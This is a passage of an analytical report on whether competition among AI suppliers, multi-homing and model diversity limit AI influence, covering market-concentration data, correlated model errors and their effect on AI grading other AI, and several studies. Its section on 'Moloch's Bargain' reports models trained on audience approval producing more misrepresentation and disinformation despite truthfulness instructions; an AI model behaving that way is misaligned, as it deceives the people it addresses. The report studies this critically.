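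The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that the dampeners fail independently. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that influence faces four dampeners, each with a 30% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.8%.

Now suppose there is a 0.2 chance that a common cause weakens all four dampeners at once. Each dampener fails with probability 0.9 if the cause is present and 0.15 if it is absent. In both cases, the dampeners fail independently of one another.

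| | Common cause absent | Common cause present | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of this situation | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Chance that a given dampener fails | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Chance that all four fail | 0.0005 | 0.66 | 0.13 |

Each dampener still fails 30% of the time, so studying them one by one would reveal no difference. But with the common cause, the chance that all four fail is about 13%, sixteen times higher than if they failed independently. Adding a fifth dampener of the same kind would cut that risk by only about 10%, compared with 70% if failures were independent.

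One plausible common cause is a dominant supplier that also serves the reviewers. If the parents, the school board, the local newspaper and the state education department all use the same assistant, the parents have few alternatives, and the people who are supposed to check its framing may share it. Narayanan and Kapoor warn of a similar danger when they argue against restricting powerful AI to a few companies. If many applications rely on one model, a weakness in that model affects them all, much as worms in the 2000s spread through computers running Microsoft Windows.

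Workflow dependence could be another common cause, because it weakens both checking and switching. If nobody can trace a harm to a model, users have no reason to leave and regulators have no case to act on. Very fast adoption could also leave every institution too little time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this possibility, although they had seen no example of it in high-stakes work.

They propose making common failures less likely, for instance by promoting competition, open models and a variety of regulators. In their reply to Thompson, however, they admit that the US government has done little of this so far, partly because it requires many decision-makers to work together. They call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction", so it gives more support to the claim that dampeners can work than to the claim that they will.

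Skeptics can reasonably reply that dampeners can also strengthen one another. If a newspaper reveals that an assistant slants its letters, some parents will switch and legislators may write a rule. Regulation and competition similarly worked in the same direction with self-driving cars. Cruise, which had deployed its cars more aggressively than its rival Waymo and had a worse safety record, lost its licence, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this was a big part of why it fell behind.

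To include this effect in the illustration, suppose that journalists expose the problem in half of the cases where the common cause is present, and that exposure reduces each dampener's chance of failing from 0.9 to 0.3. The chance that all four fail then drops from 0.13 to about 0.07. This is a large improvement, but the chance is still about eight times the figure for independent failures. The improvement also depends on exposure happening where the other dampeners are weakest. Journalists who research and edit their stories with the dominant assistant may be less likely to notice its slant. Exposure would then happen mainly in places that already had several suppliers and alert regulators.

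## Does competition keep users free to move between models?

The case against entrenchment depends partly on competition, which weakens an assistant's influence only if users can easily reach a rival and they switch to it or use it alongside the first assistant.

The best evidence on whether users move between models comes from businesses that buy access through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. There is much less evidence about people who chat with an assistant in an app.

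### Turnover among the models that developers buy

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses two datasets to study the business market. The first comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers a single connection to hundreds of models. It shows how many tokens each model processed. Tokens are the words or pieces of words by which suppliers charge. The second contains daily records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which show what models each firm used between July 2023 and June 2025.

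During 2025, the number of models on OpenRouter rose from 253 to 651, and the number of creators from 43 to 85. These running totals include models that have since disappeared. Most of the growth came from open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. By December, 75 of the 85 creators were releasing them. Only ten sold closed models, and that number had not changed since April.

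The leaders also changed quickly. In December 2025, the ten most popular models had about 60% of usage. Those ten had 20% four months earlier, and none existed ten months earlier. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point in the year. In a 2026 version for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis again report frequent turnover among models and creators.

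The leading model can change while users stay with the same supplier, so rapid turnover among leading models doesn't necessarily prevent entrenchment. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash barely moved. Most of the new model's users had apparently switched from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

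The lead can also change without anyone switching models. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier study of the same marketplace, shows traffic growing from around 50 billion tokens a day to over 250 billion between January and April 2025. Suppose a supplier had half the traffic in January and kept every customer, but all the growth went to its rivals. By April its share would be about 10%. Something similar seems to have happened on a smaller scale when Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 became popular without an immediate drop in the use of other models. New users who choose a different model add variety across the population, but existing users still get their answers from the same model.

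Fradkin was puzzled that demand for some models persisted when switching seemed so easy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens of input, against $1.25 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and scored lower on a coding test (60.4% against 72.9%), yet it remained more popular. Programmers may have seen qualities in it that the test didn't measure, trusted the brand, or used tools that worked better with it. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that old and new versions of open-weight models remain in use side by side, and suggests another reason. A firm that has tested a version in its own product and tuned its instructions to it may prefer to keep it when a stronger one appears. This is plausible, but the paper notes that its snapshot of usage can't show how often firms replace their models.

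Users also have less choice within a single kind of task than across the whole marketplace. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration, adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. Four equal suppliers give 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a monopoly gives 10,000. On OpenRouter, programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000, similar to a market with two or three equal suppliers. Translation scored close to 8,000, about the same as a market split 89% to 11% between two suppliers. The index for the whole marketplace was much lower because different companies led in different fields. The figures for each subject matter more for AI influence than the overall one, because someone who wants advice about a child's health gains little variety when programmers prefer another company.

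### How many models people use at once

Multi-homing, or using models from more than one supplier, could give people a second framing even if few of them ever leave a supplier. Estimates of how common multi-homing is range from about a third to more than four fifths. They come from the Azure records, a survey in *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026), and account data that OpenRouter licensed to Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) for *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*.

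| Source | Unit | Period | Share using two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Firms on Azure | One month, mid-2025 | Just under 50% (models) |
| Awan and colleagues | 170 individual users | Past six months, as of late 2025 | 82.4% (assistants) |
| Borri and colleagues | OpenRouter accounts | Up to 28 months, ending April 2026 | 70% (suppliers) |
| Borri and colleagues | Applications on OpenRouter | Latest month | 35.8% (models) |

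The length of the period asked about could explain a lot of the difference. Suppose a different random quarter of users try a second assistant each month. Then 25% will have used two assistants in the past month, and about 82% in the past six months. In reality, the same curious people probably do most of the experimenting, which would make the gap smaller, but a longer period can only raise the figure.

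The samples also differ. Awan and colleagues recruited people mainly through Reddit communities and professional networks. Nearly 80% used AI daily and 28% were software developers, so the survey describes enthusiasts. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service designed to offer many models. On Azure, OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones at the time, so a firm that used three models there was usually buying all three from OpenAI. A firm that also bought Claude from Amazon could still appear in Azure's records as using a single model.

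The two OpenRouter figures can both be right, even though using two suppliers is more demanding than using two models, because an account can cover everything a person or firm does over many months, while an application usually does one job. Only 35.8% of applications use a second model, so the median application sends all its requests to one. Some large applications do use a mix. Fradkin found several models in heavy use within Cline and Roo Code, two popular programming tools. But we can't tell from an application's total whether each programmer uses several models or different programmers stick to different ones.

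All four figures count a model that someone tried once the same as one they use every day. Most Azure firms that used several models put over 90% of their usage on one, which Demirer and colleagues take as a sign of experimentation. However, a substantial minority gave a second model at least 15% of their usage, and the share of firms that use several models in a month has doubled from about 25% in mid-2023.

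Even an equal split between two models might not expose anyone to two framings. A parent who translates school notices with one assistant and writes to the school board about standardised tests with another is multi-homing, but she still sees only one framing of the tests. Software often divides work in this way. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of AI programming agents, found ten that send different tasks to different models, mostly to save money on the easy ones. The agent with the most models was OpenAI's Codex CLI, and the additional models that the study names are all OpenAI's. Two others, SWE-agent and AutoCodeRover, can try a different model after a failed attempt. This is closer to a second opinion, but it happens only when an attempt visibly fails, so a slanted but well-written letter to a school board would not trigger it.

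### Consumer assistants and defaults

Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI tokens. The leaders there can be quite different from those among ordinary users. OpenAI made only temporary gains on OpenRouter in 2025, yet ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to figures collected in *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026). Developers can therefore move quickly between models while much of the public stays with one assistant.

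ChatGPT is not a monopoly, since Google's Gemini app had 750 million monthly users at the end of 2025. But the two products' user counts don't give market shares. ChatGPT's count is weekly and Gemini's is monthly, many people use both, and someone who opens Gemini once a month counts the same as someone who consults it every hour. Usage could be split evenly between the two, or most people could be getting most of their answers from ChatGPT.

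The survey of enthusiasts suggests that people can leave ChatGPT, the market leader, when they want to. Of the 21 respondents who had moved to Gemini as their main assistant, 18 came from ChatGPT, as did 11 of the 14 who had moved to Claude. These numbers are very small, and most switchers would come from ChatGPT anyway because most people started there. Awan and colleagues also found that people whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than those who came to it from a competitor. They attribute this to habit and defaults, although people who began elsewhere may have wanted something different.

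A default can also determine which model people use before they choose one. Google has about 90% of the search market, and more than two billion people a month see its AI Overviews, the AI-written answers in its search results. A parent who searches for whether standardised tests work may read one without having chosen an assistant. She could ask another assistant, but she would need some reason to doubt the first answer.

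Control of popular software doesn't guarantee that people will use the AI inside it. Microsoft has 450 million paid commercial seats for its office software, but its Copilot assistant had only 15 million paid seats in early 2026. Copilot's share of paying AI users fell from 18.8% to 11.5% between July 2025 and January 2026. In March 2026, Microsoft let Copilot customers choose Anthropic's Claude for some tasks, which Besanson attributes partly to pressure from competitors. Defaults are probably most powerful where the AI is free and users don't think of it as a separate product, as with AI answers in search results.

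### How suppliers could narrow the choice

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) describe competition among the leading developers as fierce, but warn that the economics of the industry may favour concentration later. One reason is economies of scale. If a competitive model costs $1 billion to train, a company with 100 million paying users has to recover $10 from each, while one with 10 million has to recover $100. The larger company can charge less, or spend the difference on a better model and attract more users. If this continues, the market may tip, meaning a small lead grows until rivals can't catch up. A stream of new models on OpenRouter would not rule out tipping, because even in 2025 only ten of the creators there were selling closed models.

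The other worry is vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of production. Google, for example, develops models, rents out computing power and runs the search engine and phone software through which people reach AI. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that models that appear to compete may depend on the same cloud company, chip supplier or distribution platform. This shared infrastructure lets a few companies decide which alternatives stay available and on what terms. It doesn't by itself make AI influence uniform, because the models might still frame school tests differently.

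A company in this position might use that power against its own customers. Besanson models a supplier that sells model access to other companies' applications and also runs its own application. The supplier can give rival applications slower responses, lower limits or fewer features. Users annoyed with a rival may then move to the supplier's application, but the supplier loses API fees if its rivals shrink or leave.

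Suppose a letter-writing application has 1,000 customers and pays its supplier $5 a month for each one. The supplier also has its own assistant, which earns it $20 a month per user. If the supplier slows the application down and 100 customers leave, it loses $500 a month in fees. It comes out ahead if 40 of those customers move to its assistant, which brings in $800, but loses money if only 20 do, which brings in $400. If the application can easily switch to another supplier, the original supplier risks losing the full $5,000 a month.

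In the formal model, the supplier gives its rivals worse service than it gives itself when

α × m × s × [(1 − s) + r] > p × ρ × η / q

The left side is the benefit of winning customers. It grows with α, how much an application's quality depends on the supplier's service, and with m, the supplier's profit margin on its own application. The supplier's share of the application market is s, and each rival's share is r. The right side is the API revenue at risk, which depends on the access price p, the probability ρ that a rival enters the market, how sensitive entry is to service quality (η), and the quality q that rivals receive. A supplier with a very profitable assistant and cheap API access therefore has the strongest motive to discriminate.

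The motive can also grow over time. In a two-period version that Besanson calls "open early, closed late", the supplier treats everyone equally until other companies have built their products around its model. It then lowers the quality of their service until they are only just better off staying. The cost of leaving limits how badly it can treat them, so anything that makes moving cheaper also protects the companies that never move.

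Besanson applies the model to real companies and concludes that Google and OpenAI have the strongest incentives to discriminate, but the calculation is doubtful. The paper gives Google a quality gap of about 0.27, on a scale where 1 is the best possible service. But with the values it lists (α of 0.80, a margin of 0.40, 20 rivals and a cost parameter of 1), the formula can't produce a gap above about 0.08, whatever Google's market share. The paper also assumes a single supplier and describes its company results as illustrations. Nobody has systematically measured whether suppliers discriminate like this. Anthropic, for instance, sells model access to programming tools such as Cursor that compete with its own Claude Code, and as of April 2026 there was no public evidence that it was favouring its own product.

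If suppliers did start to do this, variety could suffer even if only a few companies were affected. An independent application can offer several developers' models in one place, so that a user can compare them with a click. If a supplier makes its model slow or unavailable there, comparing the models takes two subscriptions and more effort than most people will make. A supplier's assistant might also send requests to the supplier's own tools when others are better. In Besanson's model, this happens more when users are inattentive and outsiders can't easily observe the choice of tool.

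Suppliers can also reserve their strongest model for selected partners. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about a dozen partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, while everyone else had the weaker Opus 4.7. Besanson accepts that such a restriction may be justified if the model is dangerous, but it would still leave an excluded company less able to compete with the partners.

### What works against concentration

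Open-weight models are the strongest check on a supplier that wants to cut customers off, because the developer can't take back a model that others have downloaded. In late 2025, 14 open-weight models on OpenRouter each had at least ten companies hosting them, while most closed models had only one. Open-weight models also cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed OpenRouter's records and found that by the end of the year, no open-weight model had more than a quarter of open-weight usage.

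Even with that price difference, most customers stay with closed models. The open-weight share of OpenRouter usage rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. (The introduction to the paper by Demirer and colleagues puts the share below 30% throughout, which doesn't fit the paper's own account of the year.) Customers may stay because the test scores miss real differences in quality, or because they worry about privacy, support or an unfamiliar brand.

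The number of companies hosting models is a poor measure of variety. Twenty companies that run the same open-weight model compete on price and speed, but a parent who switches between them will probably get the same framing of school tests. Some open-weight models are also trained to imitate a larger model's outputs, so models with different names may not offer independent views.

Falling prices help new suppliers and poorer users. The lowest price for a model as capable as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. But customers respond to price less than one might expect in a market with easy switching. When a company hosting an open-weight model raises its price by 10%, its usage falls by only about 10%, even though other companies host the same model. Part of that drop comes from OpenRouter's software, which can choose a host automatically, so customers may deliberately switch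 even less than this figure suggests. The closed models that most people use face little price competition of this kind and usually keep their launch price for as long as they are offered, and people who use free assistants have no price to respond to.

Routing services such as OpenRouter address the problem more directly, because they let developers change models without rebuilding the connection. Besanson agrees that they reduce a supplier's incentive to mistreat its customers. They might even dilute AI influence without anyone noticing, if an application spread the letters of forty parents across several models. But a router that always picks the cheapest adequate model would send all forty letters to the same model. Routing also helps firms with engineers more than the parents themselves, who mostly use a single app.

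A bigger limit on all of these forces is that people rarely change models because of a slant. Users can see that an assistant is slow, expensive or bad at mathematics, and suppliers who neglect those things lose business. But most participants in the autocomplete experiments didn't notice that the AI was biased, so they had no reason to look for a less biased one. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, people chose ChatGPT for its interface, Claude for the quality of its answers and DeepSeek because others had recommended it. The exception was Grok, whose users were drawn by its content policy. If everyone could choose on such grounds, several assistants would stay in business, but some people would choose one that agreed with them. That would make it harder for one framing to take over a whole town, but do little to unsettle the views of any particular parent.

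## Do rival models push people in different directions?

Competition weakens AI influence only to the extent that rival models differ. Suppose forty parents write to the school board, with ten using each of four companies' assistants. If only one assistant uses the accountability framing, the board receives ten letters that use it. If all four do, the board receives forty, as it would under a monopoly.

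### Several suppliers in one feedback loop

Qiu and colleagues analyse a loop between users and a single assistant, which amplifies itself once the loop strength passes 1. The calculation below is this report's extension of their formula to several assistants. If K assistants all learn from all M users, and every user listens to every assistant, the loop strength is K × M × λ₁ × λ₂, where λ₁ is the assistants' trust in users and λ₂ is the users' trust in assistants. The calculation assumes 100 users and sets both trust values to 0.15.

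| Arrangement | Calculation | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 100 × 0.15 × 0.15 | 2.25 |
| Four suppliers, each with 25 users of its own and no other data | 25 × 0.15 × 0.15 | 0.56 each |
| Four suppliers that learn from all users, who split their trust among them | 4 × 100 × 0.15 × 0.0375 | 2.25 |
| Four suppliers that learn from all users, who trust each one fully | 4 × 100 × 0.15 × 0.15 | 9 |

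Competition brings the loop below the threshold only when it separates the users into groups whose opinions don't mix. When the four suppliers learn from everyone, each user hears the same 100 people's opinions through four assistants. If she treats the assistants as independent sources and trusts each as much as she would a single assistant, she is worse off than under a monopoly.

It is hard to keep each assistant's data separate, because parents post their letters online, where any developer can collect them. Suppose each parent uses one assistant, but every assistant also learns from its rivals' users, only a fraction c as strongly as from its own. The loop strength is then 0.5625 × (1 + 3c). When c exceeds about 0.26, the loop strength passes 1 and the protection is lost.

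Rival models also offer less protection when the market is uneven. A supplier with 45 of the 100 users has a loop strength of 1.01 by itself, just past the threshold. Two suppliers with 50 users each would both be past it, at about 1.13, but their users might settle on different beliefs. The town would then have two entrenched views, which is better than one if the two groups still talk to each other.

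Multi-homing has a mixed effect in this model. A parent who consults all four assistants may encounter another framing, but she also carries opinions from one assistant to the next, which connects loops that were separate.

These results assume that an assistant adds up its users' confidence. If it averages their confidence instead, the loop strength is 0.15 whether there is one supplier or four with separate users. The calculation also assumes that assistants have no leanings of their own. Real models do, so the next question is whether rivals lean the same way.

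### How often models share a mistake

Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right, so their mistakes are a good place to look for differences. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. One dataset covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. Random choices among those options would match a third of the time, but the models matched about 60% of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

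Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies. This is bad for dilution, because people are most likely to switch to accurate models. In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two, and a customer could easily have assumed they were independent.

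Shared mistakes also make AI worse at reviewing other AI. When Kim and colleagues used leading models to grade the rest, each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. A school district that has a second supplier's assistant check the first assistant's report has the same problem with any error the two share.

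The researchers also simulated a job market in which each employer ranked applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews if the rankings were unrelated, but around 20% got none in the simulation. Some of that difference is reasonable, since every employer was filling the same job and a weak applicant should do badly with all of them.

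Shared training data is one likely reason that models make the same mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes failures caused by chance events during training from those caused by gaps in the data. If chance caused the failure, retraining on the same data can produce a model that gets the answer right. For learning methods that meet a certain stability condition, the probability that every version fails falls exponentially with the number of versions. A gap in the data is harder to fix. If one person in a thousand belongs to some group, a random sample of 1,000 people contains nobody from that group about 37% of the time, and every model trained on that sample will lack data on that group. A sample of 2,000 reduces the risk to about 14%.

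The proofs concern simple yes-or-no classifiers, so they apply to language models only by analogy. Still, if hardly anyone writes online about how standardised tests affect deaf children, four companies that train on the same web pages will probably all neglect the subject, however often they retrain.

### Similar compared with what?

The excess in all of these comparisons depends on the null model. Kim and colleagues assume that an AI model unconnected to the others would be equally likely to choose any wrong answer. But on exams, some wrong answers attract far more people than others.

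*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how much question difficulty can affect measures of similarity between models. Suppose two unconnected models each get 80% of questions right. If all questions are equally hard, both will be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so they will match on 68%. Now suppose half the questions are easy and both models always get them right, while each gets 60% of the hard ones right. Their accuracy is still 80%, but they match on 76% of the questions. Someone who ignored difficulty would wrongly take the extra eight percentage points as evidence that the models were connected.

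Jo and colleagues reanalysed both sets of multiple-choice questions with a null model that accounts for how difficult each question is, including how appealing each answer option is. The excess correlation shrank greatly, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

It's too early to conclude that the models are independent, though, because the researchers had to estimate question difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard, and the null model attributes the shared mistakes to difficulty. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, which presumably have a lot in common, the excess correlation almost disappeared. It returned as they added models from other companies. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough null model can explain any pattern of agreement. They recommend deciding in advance,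 on theoretical grounds, what similarity to treat as ordinary, and then checking whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices.

By that standard, the two datasets support different conclusions. In the first, which has 72 models, mostly from large companies, Jo and colleagues can't distinguish independence from a blind spot shared by all the models. In the second, which has 451 models, many of them open-weight, the models cluster by who built them rather than by what they are good at. The researchers consider this evidence of some real monoculture.

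A parent who compares four assistants gets no second opinion if all four give the same wrong answer, whether the cause is a hard question or a shared training method. The cause does matter for the remedy, because a company that trained its model differently could correct a mistake that comes from shared training but would probably repeat one that comes from misleading evidence.

### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

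Exam questions are an indirect guide to how similar the forty parents' letters would be, because a letter to a school board has no correct answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied open-ended requests directly in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 26,000 of them from real conversations, gave 100 to more than 70 models, and had each model answer each request 50 times. To measure similarity, they converted the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar content close together. Identical texts have a similarity of 1.

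Different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. Some answers shared whole phrases. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both advertised a phone case with the words "Elevate your iPhone with our". When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the answers appeared to form a large group that described time as a river and a smaller one that described it as a weaver.

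For comparison, answers to different requests had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that almost any writer's answers would exceed this baseline, because two texts about time are bound to resemble each other more than a text about time resembles one about oxygen. They propose a stricter comparison, between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. In the original study's data, these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, the level that was supposed to indicate convergence, depending on how the researchers decided that two ideas were different.

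Some of the effect remains. In the original study, 61% of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 for similarity, two to three times the rate for different ideas. But that figure comes from the part of the study in which each model repeated its own answers, so it is weak evidence that rival companies' models resemble each other. The average similarity between different models ranges from about the stricter null to roughly 0.1 above it.

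Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for 50 metaphors about time each. A language model then labelled what each answer compared time to, without using embeddings. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, and a sculptor, the next most common image, appeared in 18.4%. Some answers contained several images. A river also appeared in 90.2% of 2,150 answers from the original study's open-weight models. The supposed second group was therefore a long list of rare images, and the river was, if anything, more dominant than the original description suggested.

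Time drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, but people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and human writers might do so as often as the models do. Neither team has a usable set of human answers to check this against. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants but discarded it as a baseline because they suspected that most of the answers came from language models.

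They also found that different instructions make answers more varied. Asking a model to write as a poet who avoids clichés nearly tripled one embedding-based measure of variety across all the answers. Under the most effective instructions, the share of classifiable answers that gave the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, although the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. Most of the gain came from each model varying its own answers. Differences between models grew by only 26% on the same measure and didn't grow at all on another. With better instructions, a parent might therefore see more framings without rival assistants becoming much more different from one another.

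A supplier could add such an instruction for everyone, including parents who haven't noticed a slant. The version of *Artificial Hivemind* that Schaeffer and colleagues quote says that lasting solutions have to come from training. The current version makes the weaker claim that training is one part of the remedy, and it acknowledges that the comparison with unrelated requests isn't a matched baseline.

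### Shared forecasting errors and their effect on people

Even if models share a bias, people might not absorb it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) examined both whether models share a bias and whether people absorb it, using data from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions that had already been settled. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. Some models had probably seen the outcomes in training, but the average was still 0.78 after removing the questions where this looked likely.

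A high correlation limits what a user gains by averaging several models. If k models are equally good and their errors have a correlation of ρ, they are worth k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. For three models and a correlation of 0.77, that comes to about 1.2. Spiro gives 1.3, the formula's limit as the number of models grows.

However, part of this correlation is built into the measure. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so two models' errors on a question contain the same outcome. If two forecasters independently picked every probability at random between 0 and 1, on questions where half of the events happen, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75. Real models are much better than random, so 0.75 isn't the right baseline for them, but the example shows that zero isn't the right baseline for the observed 0.77 either.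 Spiro compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, taken from earlier research. Human forecasts on the same 568 questions would be a fairer comparison.

All three models overestimated how likely events were, by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points on average, so someone who switched from one to another would have seen the same tendency.

Spiro tested whether people had picked up the models' errors, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards the models' predictions. But they also moved towards the truth, as forecasts should when news comes in, and the models' predictions partly reflect the truth. With movement towards the eventual outcome held constant, the coefficient for the models' influence was 0.023 (p = 0.36). So where the models' forecast was 40 percentage points above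 the community's, the community moved up by about one extra point, which could easily be chance.

This result is weak evidence that there was no influence. If the true effect were as large as the estimate, a study of this size would detect it only 23% of the time. Spiro thinks a study would need about 500 questions to detect it reliably. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.027 to 0.073, and an effect at the upper end would have moved the community about three points in the same example.

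The Metaculus forecasters were also unusually hard to influence. They are experienced, and they were much more accurate than the models. The community's Brier score was 0.084, and the best model's was 0.161 (lower is better). The community forecast is also a kind of median, so it barely moves if a minority of users copy an AI.

The timing is also a problem. Spiro compared the last forecast before November 2022 with the first one after the start of February 2023, when ChatGPT had been public for only two months. The three models used to represent AI opinion came out later, so no forecaster could have consulted them in that period, and they are now several generations old. The result is therefore weak evidence about how years of using current assistants would affect people who are less sure of their own judgement.

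Spiro also compared people's biases with the models' across five subjects, including health and technology. Before ChatGPT, people tended to overestimate in the same subjects as the models did (a correlation of 0.87). Afterwards the correlation was −0.28, the opposite of what one would expect if people were absorbing the models' biases. Spiro suggests that the models learned existing human biases from their training data, and that their main danger is confirming those biases when a person might otherwise have met with disagreement.

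That is a sensible hypothesis, but five subjects are far too few to establish it. Neither correlation was statistically significant, nor was the change between them. The later figure for health rests on six questions. If the hypothesis is right, AI influence is also harder to detect. A parent who already half believed in the accountability framing wouldn't change her view when her assistant repeated it, though she might become less likely to give it up.

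### When rivals' faults cancel out

Users can benefit from competition between biased AI assistants if the biases differ enough. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) studies a user who deals with several AI companies, none of which shares her goals exactly. It shows that strategic competition can give her the full benefit of a perfectly aligned assistant. The key condition is that her goals are close to some weighted average of the companies' goals. Suppose a parent cares equally about accountability and teaching time. If one company's assistant favours accountability and another's favours teaching time, an equal mixture of the two matches her view. If both favour accountability, no weighted average matches her view, and adding more companies like them won't help.

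*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the analysis to many users with different goals. It distinguishes suppliers that can adapt their assistant to each user from those that must offer everyone the same one. Competition can still serve everyone when suppliers can't personalize, but the guarantee requires a stronger condition and further assumptions about the market. Both papers are mathematical and don't establish whether real companies' biases are different enough. Evidence that models share political leanings and mistakes gives some reason to doubt that they are.

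Independent judgements can also come from within a single system. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) compares employers who use different hiring algorithms with employers who share an ensemble, a system that combines many algorithms. In its simulations, the shared ensemble chose candidates best, closely followed by the separate algorithms, while an ordinary shared algorithm did worse than either. The ensemble did well because it drew on many independent estimates of each candidate. For the parents, this suggests that one assistant built from models that really differ could be more accurate than four near-copies. But it would still give all forty of them the same answer, which matters more for a contested question than for one with a correct answer.

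### Competing for approval

Competition might also strengthen AI influence, if suppliers win customers by having their models say what people like to hear. El and Zou (2025) tested a version of this in *Moloch's Bargain*, using two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for products, campaign messages for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the winning messages. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

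The measure of success was the share of the audience's choices that the trained model won against the original, so 50% is a tie. GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content. The table gives results for training that included the comments.

| Task | Model | Gain over a tie (points) | Type of harm | Messages with that harm, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% |
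| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% → 5.5% |

El and Zou report the harms mainly as relative increases, which look much larger than the absolute changes. The most striking, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's change from 1.7% to 4.8% of messages. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell. Two of the other headline comparisons combine different training runs. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but deceptive marketing rose only 5.7% in the run that gained 6.3 points. Llama had the 4.9% gain in votes, but the 22.3% rise in disinformation reported beside it comes from a Qwen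 run that gained 2.4 points. The general pattern is better supported than these pairings, since most kinds of harm became more common in most runs, even though the models were instructed to be truthful.

The study depends heavily on its simulated audience. El and Zou did one test with real people, who chose the trained Llama model's sales pitch over the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). They didn't repeat this test for elections or social media. The simulated people saw only the two messages, so they couldn't check a pitch against the product description. They also couldn't return a product or stop trusting a seller who had misled them. The experiment therefore shows what the pressure to please can do without the forces that normally restrain it.

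A market for assistants also differs from this experiment in that the person to be pleased is the user herself. Populist language became more common in both models' campaign messages, which hints that rivals competing for the same audience may drift in the same direction, although El and Zou didn't measure whether the two models became more alike. Suppliers who can adapt to each user can instead give the parent who likes accountability more accountability, and give her neighbour something else. That would serve both parents well by the standard of the papers on alignment through competition, which take people's goals as given. But whichever assistant the first parent tried, it would express the view she already held.

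## Does replacing a model end its influence?

Developers may replace the model behind an assistant even when its users are happy with it. A skeptic might argue that if this happens every few months, perhaps no model stays in use long enough to entrench anything. The opposing view is that developers build each new model partly from what earlier ones left behind, so a framing can outlive the model that spread it.

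### How long a model lasts

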